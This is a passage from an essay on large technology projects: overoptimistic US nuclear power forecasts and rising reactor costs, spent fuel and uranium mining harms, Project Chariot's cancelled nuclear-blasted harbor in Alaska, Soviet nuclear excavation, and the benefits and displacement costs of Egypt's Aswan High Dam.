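The forecasts for 2000 were much worse. In 1972 the AEC expected between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts, 8 to 15 times the actual capacity of about 98. By December 1974 it had cut its forecast for 1980 by about a third from the peak, but it still expected 850 to 1,400 gigawatts in 2000. Gielecki and Hewlett point out that no unit ordered by a US utility after 1973 had been completed by 1994. When the AEC made its 1974 forecast, utilities had already ordered every reactor they would complete that century.

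Part of the error came from overestimating demand. Forecasters assumed that electricity use would keep growing by 7–8% a year. At 7%, it would have grown more than sixfold between 1972 and 2000, but it only about doubled. Very roughly, that explains a factor of three. The remaining factor of three to five arose because nuclear power had a smaller share of the market than forecast.

Goodman and Krymm recognized that the outlook for nuclear power had come to depend on the forecaster's optimism and the date of the forecast, but they still projected 1,355 gigawatts worldwide by 1990 and 3,600 by 2000 in their reference case. The world had about 318 at the start of 1990. They had good reason to expect nuclear fuel to be comparatively cheap, since the price of oil had just quadrupled. They estimated that it would cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil, and that the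 savings would repay a nuclear plant's extra construction cost within four years. They were right about the cheap fuel, but the plants turned out to be expensive.

Utilities spent heavily because of these expectations. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*, US companies had ordered 259 nuclear units, of which 104 were operable in 2011 and 28 had shut permanently. Nearly half of the orders never produced a working plant. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency, started five reactors to meet the growth in demand planners expected in the Pacific Northwest. It finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the others.

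The forecasts also made a second technology seem necessary. If the world built thousands of reactors, cheap uranium would run short, and Goodman and Krymm calculated that assured low-cost reserves would be almost gone by 1990. This expected shortage was the main argument for the breeder, a reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The US government spent more than $1 billion on a demonstration breeder at Clinch River in Tennessee before Congress ended the project in 1983.

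### Why the plants cost so much

Manufacturers expected reactors to get cheaper with experience, as most manufactured goods do, but in the United States they got more expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) found that later US plants of a given design usually cost more than the first one. Over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering services and labor supervision. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that rise. In recent projects, workers installed materials far more slowly than industry estimates assumed.

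These findings count against blaming regulation for everything, but regulation clearly mattered. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC required equipment changes and shut several plants until their owners complied. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed the government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 1955 to 1973, argued in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* that licensing had become slow and full of lawsuits because the public had never agreed to the technology, so opponents and supporters fought over each plant separately.

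Construction costs rose even in France, where a single state utility built 58 reactors of a few standard designs under stable rules, and nuclear power came to supply about three-quarters of the country's electricity. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Arnulf Grubler, 2010) reconstructed the program's spending from public records and concluded that real construction costs had risen substantially, which it called "negative learning". *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque, 2015) used later figures from France's national auditor and found a much milder rise, with costs falling when the builders repeated a design and rising when they moved to a larger one.

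*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Jessica Lovering and colleagues, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. It reports mild cost increases in several countries and falling costs in South Korea, and concludes that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the study included misleading data on early experimental reactors and hid real costs by using the "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest. Leaving out interest hides much of the cost of delay. At 7% interest, with spending spread evenly over construction, financing adds about 19% to the bill if construction takes five years and about 54% if it takes twelve.

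Overnight cost is still the right measure of whether builders became more efficient, but a customer needs to know the full cost. The Korean figures are harder to check because they came from the state-controlled utility that built the plants. On balance, the evidence suggests that costs can hold steady or fall when one experienced organization keeps building the same design. The American forecasts assumed those savings, but dozens of utilities were ordering different plants from several manufacturers.

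Recent projects in Europe and the United States have also run late and over budget. The two newest large US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost around $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. France's Flamanville 3 joined the grid in December 2024, twelve years behind schedule and at about four times its original budget after inflation. In Britain, the French utility EDF approved the two-reactor Hinkley Point C in 2016 at £18 billion. By February 2026 its estimate was £35 billion in the same prices, with the first unit due in 2030. Large dams also tend to exceed their budgets. Builders in China often finish a reactor in five or six years, and a Korean company completed four in the United Arab Emirates between 2020 and 2024.

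Large forecasts have also returned. In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of 400 gigawatts of US nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100. Reaching it would mean adding 12 gigawatts a year for 25 years. The country's fastest five-year pace was about 6 gigawatts a year, between 1970 and 1975, according to Energy Information Administration figures. That record doesn't rule the goal out, but supporters need to explain how the industry could double its best pace and sustain it for 25 years.

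### Waste, mines and the cost of accidents

Shareholders and customers bore most of the losses from unfinished plants. The finished reactors created longer-lasting obligations, the best known of which is managing spent fuel.

When utilities built most US reactors, they expected to store spent fuel on site only briefly before sending it to a central plant for reprocessing, which separates reusable uranium and plutonium from the waste. The country abandoned reprocessing because of its cost and the fear that the plutonium would end up in weapons. In 1982 Congress decided to bury the waste deep underground, and in 1987 it narrowed the search for a site to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Gielecki and Hewlett record that the opening date slipped from 1998 to 2003 and then to 2010. Congress stopped funding the project in 2011, and the country still has no repository for spent fuel. Gielecki and Hewlett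 also cited a projection that spent fuel would reach 85,000 metric tons by 2030. The total passed that amount around 2021, and taxpayers have paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages because the government did not collect the fuel.

The physical danger is much smaller than the political failure suggests. Weinberg, in *Nuclear Energy* (1979), called the waste "a nuisance" with many possible solutions. He wrote that a reactor produces only about two cubic meters of the most dangerous waste a year, and that after roughly 1,000 years this waste is no more hazardous than the uranium it came from. Both figures fit waste from reprocessing better than the whole spent fuel that the United States has. That fuel still contains its plutonium, so it takes more than 100,000 years to become as harmless as uranium ore. The government's rules required a repository to isolate the waste for 10,000 years.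 Finland has built a deep repository, so the engineering is feasible. But American plants have run for decades on a promise of disposal that the government has not kept.

Uranium mining did far more documented harm to people, but civilian power was responsible for only part of it. The AEC was the only legal buyer of US uranium for most of the period from the late 1940s to 1970, and it bought mainly for weapons. Miners on the Colorado Plateau, many of them Navajo, worked in badly ventilated tunnels and breathed radioactive radon. *Uranium Mining and Lung Cancer Among Navajo Men in New Mexico and Arizona* (Gilliland et al., 2000) found that 63 of the 94 Navajo men who developed lung cancer between 1969 and 1993 had been uranium miners. Lung cancer takes many years to develop, so most of these cases trace back to mining for the weapons program.

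Power companies became the main customers for uranium in the 1970s, and they share responsibility for what followed. In July 1979 a dam failed at a uranium mill that had opened two years earlier in Church Rock, New Mexico. It released more than 1,000 tons of radioactive waste and about 94 million gallons of contaminated water into a river that Navajo families used for their livestock. That summer, Weinberg reassured readers that mills usually stored such waste "in remote places". More than 500 abandoned uranium mines remain on Navajo land. Most people living near them did not receive the electricity, and the government has yet to clean up most of the mines.

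The public also took on much of the financial risk of an accident. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people and do up to $7 billion of property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total compensation for an accident at $560 million, or 8% of the worst-case damage. The government guaranteed $500 million of it. Today the nuclear industry funds a pool of about $16 billion. The Japanese government estimates that cleanup and compensation after the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns will cost 23.4 trillion yen, about $160 billion. Because companies don't pay to insure against losses above the cap, the price of nuclear electricity excludes part of the risk. The size of this subsidy depends mainly on how likely a severe accident is.

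### Weinberg's Faustian bargain

Weinberg described these obligations more frankly than most of his colleagues. In a 1971 lecture, published in *Science* in 1972, he said that "we nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain with society". He said nuclear scientists were offering an inexhaustible source of energy, the breeder reactor, and in the meantime ordinary reactors that produced energy more cheaply than fossil fuel and with almost no pollution. In return, society would have to be more vigilant than it was used to, and maintain the institutions that oversaw nuclear power for much longer than institutions usually last.

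Weinberg worried about accidents far more than waste. The best official estimate, from a 1975 study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, was that each reactor had a 1-in-20,000 chance per year of a meltdown that released a significant amount of radioactivity. Weinberg calculated that 100 reactors would have such an accident about once every 200 years. But if nuclear power became the world's main energy source, 10,000 reactors would have one every two years, and he doubted the public would accept that. In *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, he added that a system of that size would have to retire and replace 300 reactors a year, and asked whether this was credible.

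Rasmussen's estimate has been more accurate than the capacity forecasts. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. Four reactors have melted down and released large amounts of radioactivity, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times his central figure but within the tenfold margin of error he allowed. The comparison is loose, because he studied American reactors, Chernobyl's had a very different design, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima.

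Weinberg wanted to manage the risk by confining reactors to about 100 isolated sites, each with a permanent, highly trained staff. Even after Three Mile Island he expected people to master the technology, and reminded readers that Goethe's Faust is saved in the end. He acknowledged that better equipment, staff and security might make nuclear power too expensive to compete.

Two decades after the lecture, Weinberg asked whether each side had kept its part of the bargain. He counted ordinary reactors as a success (Weinberg, 1996, *社会制度と原子力(その2)*, the Japanese translation of a 1995 essay). Some had failed financially, but on average they produced electricity more cheaply than oil, and in places more cheaply than coal. Breeders also worked, and France's Phénix produced 1.13 new atoms of plutonium for every one it burned, but they cost too much to be useful. In 1972 an ordinary reactor cost about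 $400 per kilowatt of capacity. Weinberg and his colleagues expected a breeder to cost $100 more, so it would pay for itself once uranium reached about $75 a kilogram. By 1991 the cost of ordinary reactors had risen about fivefold, while US prices in general had more than tripled. If breeders still cost a quarter more, the difference was now $500 per kilowatt, and uranium would have to cost over $500 a kilogram to justify it, compared with an actual price of about $15.

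So society received much less than Weinberg had offered but must still provide the long-term care. A smaller industry has fewer accidents and less waste, but even one reactor's spent fuel needs guarding or burying. In the Oak Ridge National Laboratory interview *A visit with Alvin Weinberg* (1995), he said that if he could direct the laboratory again, he would make waste disposal the top priority. He was still willing to set aside the reactor sites forever in exchange for nuclear energy.

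### Deaths from using less nuclear power

Weinberg also insisted on weighing the consequences of giving up nuclear power. In 1979 he estimated that a halt to new US reactors from 1985 could mean burning about a billion more tons of coal by 2000. Coal smoke contains fine particles that cause heart and lung disease, and burning coal warms the climate, a danger he was already warning about.

In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, climate scientists then at a NASA institute, estimated how many deaths nuclear power had prevented. They assumed that coal, with a little gas, would otherwise have supplied the electricity that the world's reactors produced between 1971 and 2009. They multiplied that electricity by published estimates of deaths per unit, roughly 29 per terawatt-hour for coal, and concluded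 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution and caused about 4,900. At the rate for coal, Weinberg's extra billion tons, enough for roughly 2,000 terawatt-hours, would have killed nearly 60,000 people.

Kharecha and Hansen applied one death rate to every country and decade, although dirty plants near crowded cities kill more people than plants with good filters. The rate came from a review of European power plants and was uncertain by about a factor of four in either direction. The counterfactual is also uncertain, because without reactors some countries would have burned more gas, built more hydropower or used less electricity. But even if the true number of deaths prevented were a tenth of their estimate, it would still be dozens of times the number of deaths they attributed to nuclear power.

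Germany provides a more direct test because it closed working reactors. It shut 8 of its 17 immediately after Fukushima and the last three in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to train a statistical model of how each German power plant responded to demand, fuel prices and the supply of wind and solar power. They used it to estimate what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. Their 2019 working paper estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and put the total cost at $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion. In both, deaths from air pollution make up most of the cost, which is far larger than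 any reasonable estimate of the savings from avoided accidents and waste.

The model holds the growth of wind and solar power fixed, so the study overstates the harm if the decision to leave nuclear power led Germany to build renewables faster. Defenders of the phase-out argue that it did, and they may be partly right over the long run. But Germany could have built the same wind and solar farms and closed coal plants first. It had already paid for its reactors and had to dispose of decades of waste anyway, so closing them early avoided only a little additional waste and the risk of future accidents.

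*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, 2019) found that closing reactors in Japan also did harm by raising electricity prices, which led people to use less heating. It estimated that this caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 cities studied.

These studies make a strong case against closing safe, working reactors while coal plants are still running. They are weaker evidence for building new ones, because a country that spends $35 billion on two reactors can't spend that money on anything else, which might include more clean electricity from other sources. The US utilities that canceled reactor orders in the 1970s and 1980s did so mostly because of high costs and slow growth in demand. Where they burned coal instead, people died from the pollution, but fear of radiation was only one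 of the reasons the reactors were canceled.

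## Project Chariot, the nuclear-blasted harbour that was refused

Fear of radiation did far more to stop Plowshare, another AEC program, which planned to use nuclear explosives for civil engineering. The AEC started Plowshare in June 1957 and put its weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in charge. The physicist Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, directed the laboratory and was Plowshare's best-known promoter. In 1959 he told Alaskans, "If your mountain is not in the right place, just drop us a card."

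Hydrogen bombs made the idea look practical. They need a small fission explosion to set them off, but they get most of their energy from fusion, so they are cheaper and leave less radioactivity than fission bombs of the same power. In September 1957 the AEC exploded a 1.7-kiloton device (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT) deep under a mesa in Nevada, and the radioactivity stayed underground. Nordyke (1996), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, records that the test gave Plowshare's scientists great confidence. But it was weak evidence about digging a harbor, because a blast that does that has to break through the surface.

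The biggest goal was a sea-level canal across Central America to replace the Panama Canal, whose locks an enemy could easily disable. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Plowshare Program Fact Sheet* (1962) cites a study in which nuclear explosives would dig such a canal for about a third of the usual cost and in half the time. The engineers first needed practice, which they would get from Project Chariot, a plan to blast a harbor near Cape Thompson in northwestern Alaska.

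### A harbor on a frozen coast

The AEC wanted a site in the United States that had suitable rock, might have lasting use, and would allow it to protect people and wildlife. It chose the mouth of Ogotoruk Creek, 32 miles from Point Hope, a village of the Iñupiat, the Indigenous people of northern Alaska. About 740 people lived in the three villages within 100 miles. In 1958 the AEC applied for about 1,600 square miles of public land. The official notice gave the area as 40 square miles, and the government took almost eight months to correct it.

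At first the AEC said the harbor would open up nearby mineral deposits, and Teller toured Alaska promising that coal would stimulate the local economy. According to Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024), residents replied that they didn't need a harbor that would be frozen nine months a year, and that the coal was far away and accessible only by dog team. A port open for three months instead of twelve can load only about a quarter as much coal, so the construction cost per ton is about four times as high. Coal mined during the other nine months also needs storage.

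Two months before the AEC announced the project in June 1958, Péwé, Hopkins and Lachenbruch (1958) explained in a report for the agency, *Engineering Geology Bearing on Harbor Site Selection Along the Northwest Coast*, that ice closed the coast for seven months a year at Nome and for ten or eleven at Point Barrow. Ships could not normally reach Point Hope, which lies between the two, before late June.

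Surveys that summer raised "substantial doubt" that the minerals were worth mining even with a harbor. In spring 1959 the AEC decided to continue with Chariot as an excavation experiment, though it would probably have no commercial use. The agency cut the planned explosion from 2,400 kilotons to 460, and later to 280. Yet in 1960, when the AEC expected no benefit from Chariot except information, Teller published an article in *Popular Mechanics* that still described a 2,400-kiloton blast and promised harbors "wherever one is needed".

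A port can operate on this coast despite the ice. Since 1989 the Red Dog zinc mine has shipped its ore from a conventionally built port near Kivalina, the next village to the south, during a season of about 100 days a year. But zinc ore is worth far more per ton than coal, and the mine's owners knew what they would ship before the port was built.

### Lichen, caribou and people

The AEC appointed a committee on Chariot's environmental effects in February 1959, and fieldwork started that May. According to Distillations, the project's few early opponents persuaded the AEC to hire biologists from the University of Alaska. The AEC published the resulting 42 studies in 1966 as *Environment of Cape Thompson region, Alaska*. Many people regard them as the first environmental impact statement, a document US law has required for major federal projects since 1970.

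The most important finding concerned food. Most plants take up fallout from the soil, which dilutes it. Lichens take their water and nutrients directly from the air, so they collect fallout undiluted. Caribou eat lichens in winter, and the Iñupiat eat caribou. Viereck (1964), in *Radioactivity Report*, collected the measurements for Alaska's wildlife department:

- Lichens contained 10 to 100 times as much strontium-90 and cesium-137, two long-lived products of fission, as most other plants.
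- Caribou meat contained 3 to 300 times as much cesium as beef.
- Alaskans who ate caribou were adding strontium to their bones at about four times the average US rate.
- People in the inland village of Anaktuvuk Pass carried an average of 421 nanocuries of cesium in 1962, some 50 to 100 times as much as people in temperate countries.

All this came from earlier weapons tests, even though northern Alaska had received less than half as much fallout per square mile as the central United States.

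The dose from these levels was modest, although Distillations calls them alarmingly high. By a rough calculation, 421 nanocuries of cesium gives an adult about half a millisievert a year, around a fifth of the average dose from natural sources. Point Hope is also on the coast, where people ate less caribou than in Anaktuvuk Pass. The food chain mattered for Chariot because predictions based on how much fallout landed on the ground could greatly underestimate how much people would eat. The contamination would also last. The dissertation *Fallout Strontium-90 and Cesium-137 in Northern Alaskan Ecosystems During 1959-1970* found that lichens took more than ten years to lose half their cesium.

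The AEC could have suspected some of this before the fieldwork began. Viereck notes that in 1958 a Norwegian researcher found far more strontium in reindeer bones than in the bones of sheep grazing the same area, and suggested that lichens were the reason.

### The dispute over the evidence

In August 1960 John Wolfe, the AEC ecologist who chaired the environmental committee, told reporters there were "no biological objections" to the blast. That December he said, "We know now" that the blast would not affect the villagers' health or food. But researchers had started sampling caribou meat near the site only in the summer of 1960, and they did not measure radioactivity in the villagers' bodies until 1962.

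Some University of Alaska biologists objected to how the AEC presented the risks. The university's *Look before detonating nukes* recounts that Leslie Viereck, who later compiled the radioactivity figures, resigned from the project in 1961, and the university then declined to keep him on staff. In 1962 it fired William Pruitt, who had studied the caribou, after he resisted changes to his report and criticized Chariot in public. The university gave Viereck and Pruitt honorary doctorates in 1993, having given one to Teller in 1959.

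Sierra Club Bulletin's *Project Chariot* (1961), a reprint of a critique by the Alaska Conservation Society, argued that the agency promoting the project should not also interpret the data. It compared this to asking the tobacco industry to study smoking, and called for an independent team of scientists. The AEC pointed out that Wolfe was the only committee member on its staff, and that a separate panel of outside experts had judged the project apparently safe. It also asked Paul Sears, a Yale conservation scientist, to lead a further review. The Bulletin had quoted Sears on the folly of assuming that whatever is technically possible is justified, so he would have been a surprising choice if the agency wanted only approval.

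The people of Point Hope opposed the blast before the experts had agreed. They knew that fallout from a 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll had driven Pacific islanders from their homes. Their village council wrote letters of protest questioning the AEC's right to use land where they hunted. Pell (2023), in *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?*, quotes Kitty Kinneeveauk telling AEC officials in March 1960, "I'm pretty sure you don't like to see your homeland blasted." The AEC planned to fire in early spring, when snow covered the plants and most birds were away, and expected to interrupt hunting for a few weeks or months. The villagers would have borne nearly all the risk of a project whose benefits, if any, would have gone to canal builders thousands of miles away.

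By 1961 Alaska's governor also opposed the project, and the Sierra Club's board supported his opposition pending a fuller study. Two other Plowshare tests then made the AEC's assurances harder to believe. In December 1961 an underground explosion in New Mexico, which the AEC had designed to contain its radioactivity, leaked a radioactive cloud in front of invited reporters. In July 1962 a 104-kiloton test called Sedan dug a crater 330 feet deep in Nevada. Winds carried detectable fallout as far as Illinois, and radioactive iodine turned up in milk in Utah.

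On August 24, 1962, the AEC announced that it was deferring a decision on Chariot because some of the data it wanted was now available or could come from other experiments. It did not mention the opposition. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Chariot, Alaska, Site* now attributes the cancellation to strong public opposition. Both explanations are probably right, since opposition had made the blast politically difficult and Sedan had already provided some of the information that was Chariot's only remaining benefit. The AEC never formally canceled the project, but it handed the site to a Navy research laboratory in 1963.

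### The buried soil

No nuclear device ever reached Cape Thompson, but in August 1962 the US Geological Survey brought in soil containing fallout from a Nevada explosion to see how water would move the fallout through Arctic ground. The soil contained about 26 millicuries of radioactivity, including 6 of cesium-137. Afterward the scientists buried the contaminated material in a mound under four feet of clean earth, without a fence or warning sign.

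The villagers learned of the burial only 30 years later, when Dan O'Neill, a University of Alaska researcher writing a book about Chariot, obtained the documents. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Burial of A-Waste in Alaska in '62 Disclosed* (1992) reported that the mound held about 15,000 pounds of soil, and that an AEC official had complained at the time that the burial apparently exceeded permitted levels by 1,000 times. People in Point Hope wondered whether it explained their rising cancer rates. Studies in the 1980s had found mostly lung and cervical cancers, which doctors do not usually associate with radiation, and pointed to heavy smoking and a lack of early screening. But there were so many of these cases that a smaller, unusual cause would have been hard to detect.

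Federal and state reviewers concluded that the mound had never endangered anyone, and officials at first decided to leave it alone. This did not reassure residents, and in 1993 the Energy Department shipped 162 cubic yards of soil to Nevada. In 2014 it removed 786 tons of soil contaminated with diesel that drillers had used in the project's boreholes. The radioactive soil probably did little physical harm, but the secrecy gave the villagers good reason to distrust later assurances.

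### Soviet craters

The Soviet Union went further with nuclear excavation. Nordyke counts 122 Soviet explosions for civilian purposes between 1965 and 1988, ten of them intended to reshape the surface. The first, in January 1965, was a 140-kiloton blast in the dry bed of the Chagan River in Kazakhstan. It left a crater 408 meters wide and 100 meters deep, with a raised lip that dammed the river. The crater and the reservoir behind it held about 16 million cubic meters of water. Herders were still using the water for cattle in the 1990s.

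Nuclear explosives could make a useful reservoir, but about 20% of the radioactivity escaped into the air, and monitors detected it over Japan. In the 1990s, radiation on the crater's lip was still more than 100 times the natural level, though it fell to normal within about 150 meters. Soviet planners had spoken of more than 50 such reservoirs but stopped after a few experiments.

The Chagan test also gives some idea of how much radioactivity Chariot might have released. The AEC expected about 3% to escape. That estimate was not absurd, since a second Soviet blast in 1965, much smaller and buried deeper for its power, released 3.5%. Adjusted for power, Chariot's largest device would have been about a fifth deeper than Chagan's, which should have reduced the leak, but only about as deep as the device in the Sedan test, whose fallout had reached Illinois.

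The largest Soviet plan was a canal to carry water from the Pechora River, which flows to the Arctic, into the Kama and on to the shrinking Caspian Sea. Engineers proposed to blast 65 of its 112 kilometers with several hundred nuclear explosives, and expected this to cut the cost by half to two-thirds. In 1971 they tested the idea in waterlogged ground with three 15-kiloton devices. The blasts dug a trench 700 meters long, but its sides slumped until it was only 10 to 15 meters deep. The United States and Sweden detected the fallout and protested that the test violated the 1963 treaty against spreading radioactive debris across borders. Soviet officials defended the canal for years, but had largely abandoned it by the mid-1980s, along with the plan to send Siberian water toward the Aral Sea.

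### What refusing Chariot cost

The United States seems to have lost very little by not building the harbour. The most obvious possible loss was access to coal. *Arctic Coal* (Higman, McKittrick and Coil, 2018) puts 88% of Alaska's identified coal in its Arctic deposits, but the state's only active mine was elsewhere. Decades after Chariot, Petroleum News reported that the obstacle was the lack of an economical way to move the coal out. A harbour at Cape Thompson would not have solved this by itself, because reaching the coal would still have required a long road or railway. The AEC's own surveyors had also doubted that a port would make the area's minerals profitable.

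Losing the information from Chariot also mattered little, because Plowshare continued without it. The AEC carried out more cratering tests in Nevada until 1968, and a federal commission spent six years studying the Central American canal. The commission found that fallout might force up to 30,000 people to evacuate, and in 1970 it advised against basing canal policy on nuclear excavation. Plowshare later tried to release natural gas from dense rock, and spent about $82 million on three tests without selling any of the gas. When the government ended Plowshare in 1977, the program had exploded 35 devices and spent $700 million without achieving any of its aims.

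This record is partly linked to the refusal, because the public hostility that stopped Chariot also weakened the rest of Plowshare. But the Soviet program faced much less public pressure and did not produce a canal either.

Little was lost by delaying Chariot because nobody was waiting for the harbor. The AEC could also study craters in Nevada, though some of the fallout then reached people in Utah. These conditions are unusual. When Germany closed its reactors, people were already using the electricity. A fair test of whether little is generally lost by refusing projects would need a set of refused projects that includes promising ones, which is hard to assemble. A finished dam's output can be compared with the forecast, but the benefits and harms of a refused project remain estimates. In Chariot's case, nobody can know whether the AEC was right that the villagers would have been safe.

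## The Aswan High Dam, whose benefits came at a permanent cost

The United States lost little by refusing Chariot because hardly anyone needed the harbor. Egypt badly needed the water its government promised from the Aswan High Dam, and the dam delivered most of the promised benefits. It also permanently flooded much of the homeland of the Nubians, a people with their own languages who have lived along the Nile in southern Egypt and northern Sudan since antiquity.

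Egypt gets almost no rain, so its farms depend on the Nile. The river carried an average of about 84 cubic kilometers of water a year to Aswan, roughly 80% of it between August and October. About 32 cubic kilometers a year ran unused into the Mediterranean. An older dam at Aswan, completed by the British in 1902 and raised in 1912 and 1933, could hold about 5 cubic kilometers. That was enough to save some autumn water for the following summer, but not to carry water over from a wet year to a dry one.

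The army officers who took power in 1952 adopted a plan for a far larger dam upstream. When the United States withdrew its offer to finance it in July 1956, President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal and said the canal's revenue would pay for the dam. Soviet loans and engineers then helped Egypt build it between 1960 and 1970. Yearley (2021) calls it the centerpiece of Egypt's ten-year development plan, and *Development and Large Dams* (2012) lists it among the dams that newly independent countries treated as symbols of national pride.

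### The promises and the results

The government made several separate promises, and they did not all turn out equally well:

| Promise | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Summer water, so that farmers could grow two or more crops a year | Kept. About 400,000 hectares in Upper Egypt changed from one crop after the flood to year-round irrigation |
| About 550,000 hectares of new farmland | Partly kept. The state had reclaimed about 380,000 by the mid-1970s, much of it poor land |
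| Protection from Nile floods | Kept |
| Protection from drought | Kept, though narrowly in the 1980s |
| About 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, largely for industry | Mostly kept. Output was often below the target, but the dam supplied about half of Egypt's electricity in the 1970s |

The dam fell furthest short of its promise of new farmland. Even the figure of 380,000 hectares overstates the dam's contribution, because the count starts in 1952, before the dam stored any water. Many of the new farms were on desert sand that needed years of work and a great deal of water. Meanwhile, growing towns were covering some of the best old fields in the Nile Valley.

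The dam's share of Egypt's electricity later fell to about 15%, but only because demand grew so much. The power supplied a fertilizer factory at Aswan and a large aluminum smelter at Nag Hammadi, much as the government had intended.

Evaporation from the new lake, Lake Nasser, used up part of the water the dam saved. Egypt and Sudan divided the river in a 1959 treaty that assumed the lake would lose 10 cubic kilometers a year:

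| Cubic kilometers a year | Before the dam | Under the 1959 treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt | 48 | 55.5 |
| Sudan | 4 | 18.5 |
| Unused flow to the sea | 32 | 0 |
| Evaporation from the lake | 0 | 10 |

Egypt's guaranteed share therefore rose by only 16%. The more important gain was that the water now arrived when farmers needed it.

### The droughts of the 1980s

Protection from drought was the hardest promise to keep, because dry years on the Nile tend to come in runs. Harold Hurst, a British hydrologist who worked for the Egyptian government, showed this in 1951. With the clustering he measured, evening out the flow over 100 years takes about 5 times as much storage as doing so over 10 years, compared with about 3.2 times if each year's flow were independent of the last. Egypt needed an enormous reservoir and could not have tested the idea with a dam a tenth of the size. Yates and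 Strzepek (1998) note that Lake Nasser can hold more than twice the river's average annual flow, so Egypt can save the surplus from wet years for dry ones.

Soon after the lake first filled, the river entered a dry period. From 1979 to 1987 its flow was below average almost every year, and in 1984 it was among the lowest of the century. Egypt kept irrigating by drawing down the lake. By July 1988 the surface had fallen to about 151 meters above sea level, about 4 meters above the point where the usable storage ends. Heavy rain in Ethiopia and Sudan then started to refill the lake. The rain also flooded Khartoum, Sudan's capital, but the dam kept the floodwater from reaching Egypt.

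Without the dam, Egypt would probably have lost much of its summer rice and cotton for several years and paid heavily for imports, a severe loss for a poor country. Defenders of the dam sometimes suggest that it saved Egypt from a famine as terrible as Ethiopia's in those years, but war as well as drought caused that famine, and Egypt was not at war and could import food. Even with the dam, another year or two of drought would have forced deep cuts in irrigation.

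### The value to Egypt's economy

Strzepek, Yohe and colleagues (2008), in *The value of the high Aswan Dam to the Egyptian economy*, estimated what the dam's benefits were worth. They used a computable general equilibrium model, which represents a whole economy, so a change in the water supply also affects prices, investment and output in other sectors. They compared Egypt's actual economy in 1997 with the same economy under the river's natural flows, using a 72-year record from before the dam.

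A steady supply of water made river transport more productive and let farmers switch to more valuable summer crops, which together were worth 4.9 billion Egyptian pounds a year. Extra investment in farming and transport added 1.1 billion, assuming Egypt could attract foreign capital without driving up its own interest rates. The last benefit was a risk premium, the amount people would pay to replace an uncertain income with a steady one of the same average size. It was worth 1.1 billion pounds if Egyptians disliked risk modestly and perhaps 4.4 billion if they disliked it strongly. The total was 7.1 to 10.3 billion pounds, or 2.7% to 4.0% of Egypt's GDP.

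These items account for the entire total, so Strzepek and colleagues did not separately deduct the cost of the dam, the eroding coast or what the Nubians lost. Deducting the construction cost alone would not change the conclusion. The dam cost about $1 billion, or around $5 billion in 1997 prices, and 7% interest on that is about 1.2 billion pounds a year, a sixth of the lower estimate. The estimate also has no separate item for electricity, so it may leave out some of the gain.

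Comparing the High Dam with the natural river probably makes the dam look better than it should. Without the dam, Egypt would hardly have put up with the natural river for another 30 years. Hurst had proposed storing water in the lakes of East Africa, where less would evaporate, though Egypt would then have depended on agreements with several countries upstream. Egypt could also have burned more oil and gas for electricity. Abdel Rahman (1980) compared the dam's power with alternatives, asking what it would have cost the economy to produce output of equal value by other methods. Measured against the best alternative, the dam's advantage was smaller than the model implies but probably still large, because nothing else within Egypt's borders could store nearly as much water.

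### What the lake flooded

The dam displaced about 50,000 Nubians in Egypt and a similar number in Sudan, most of them in 1963 and 1964. Egypt moved its Nubians to new settlements around Kom Ombo, north of Aswan, where many houses were unfinished when families arrived. National Geographic reports that the settlements were criticized for their shoddy construction and their distance from the Nile, a hardship for people used to farming its banks. Sudan moved most of its displaced Nubians hundreds of kilometers to Khashm el-Girba, where silt soon filled much of the reservoir meant to water their new fields. The 1959 treaty obliged Egypt to pay Sudan 15 million pounds in compensation, or about 300 pounds for each person displaced there.

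*On Nubian memory, constitutional promises, and the right of return* (2026), written by a third-generation Nubian and published by Al Manassa, describes extreme poverty and almost no employment in Old Nubia in the early 20th century. Many men had left to work in Cairo. The older dam was partly responsible, since its original reservoir and both enlargements had flooded Nubian land. The government therefore had 60 years of evidence of how a reservoir at Aswan would affect the people living upstream.

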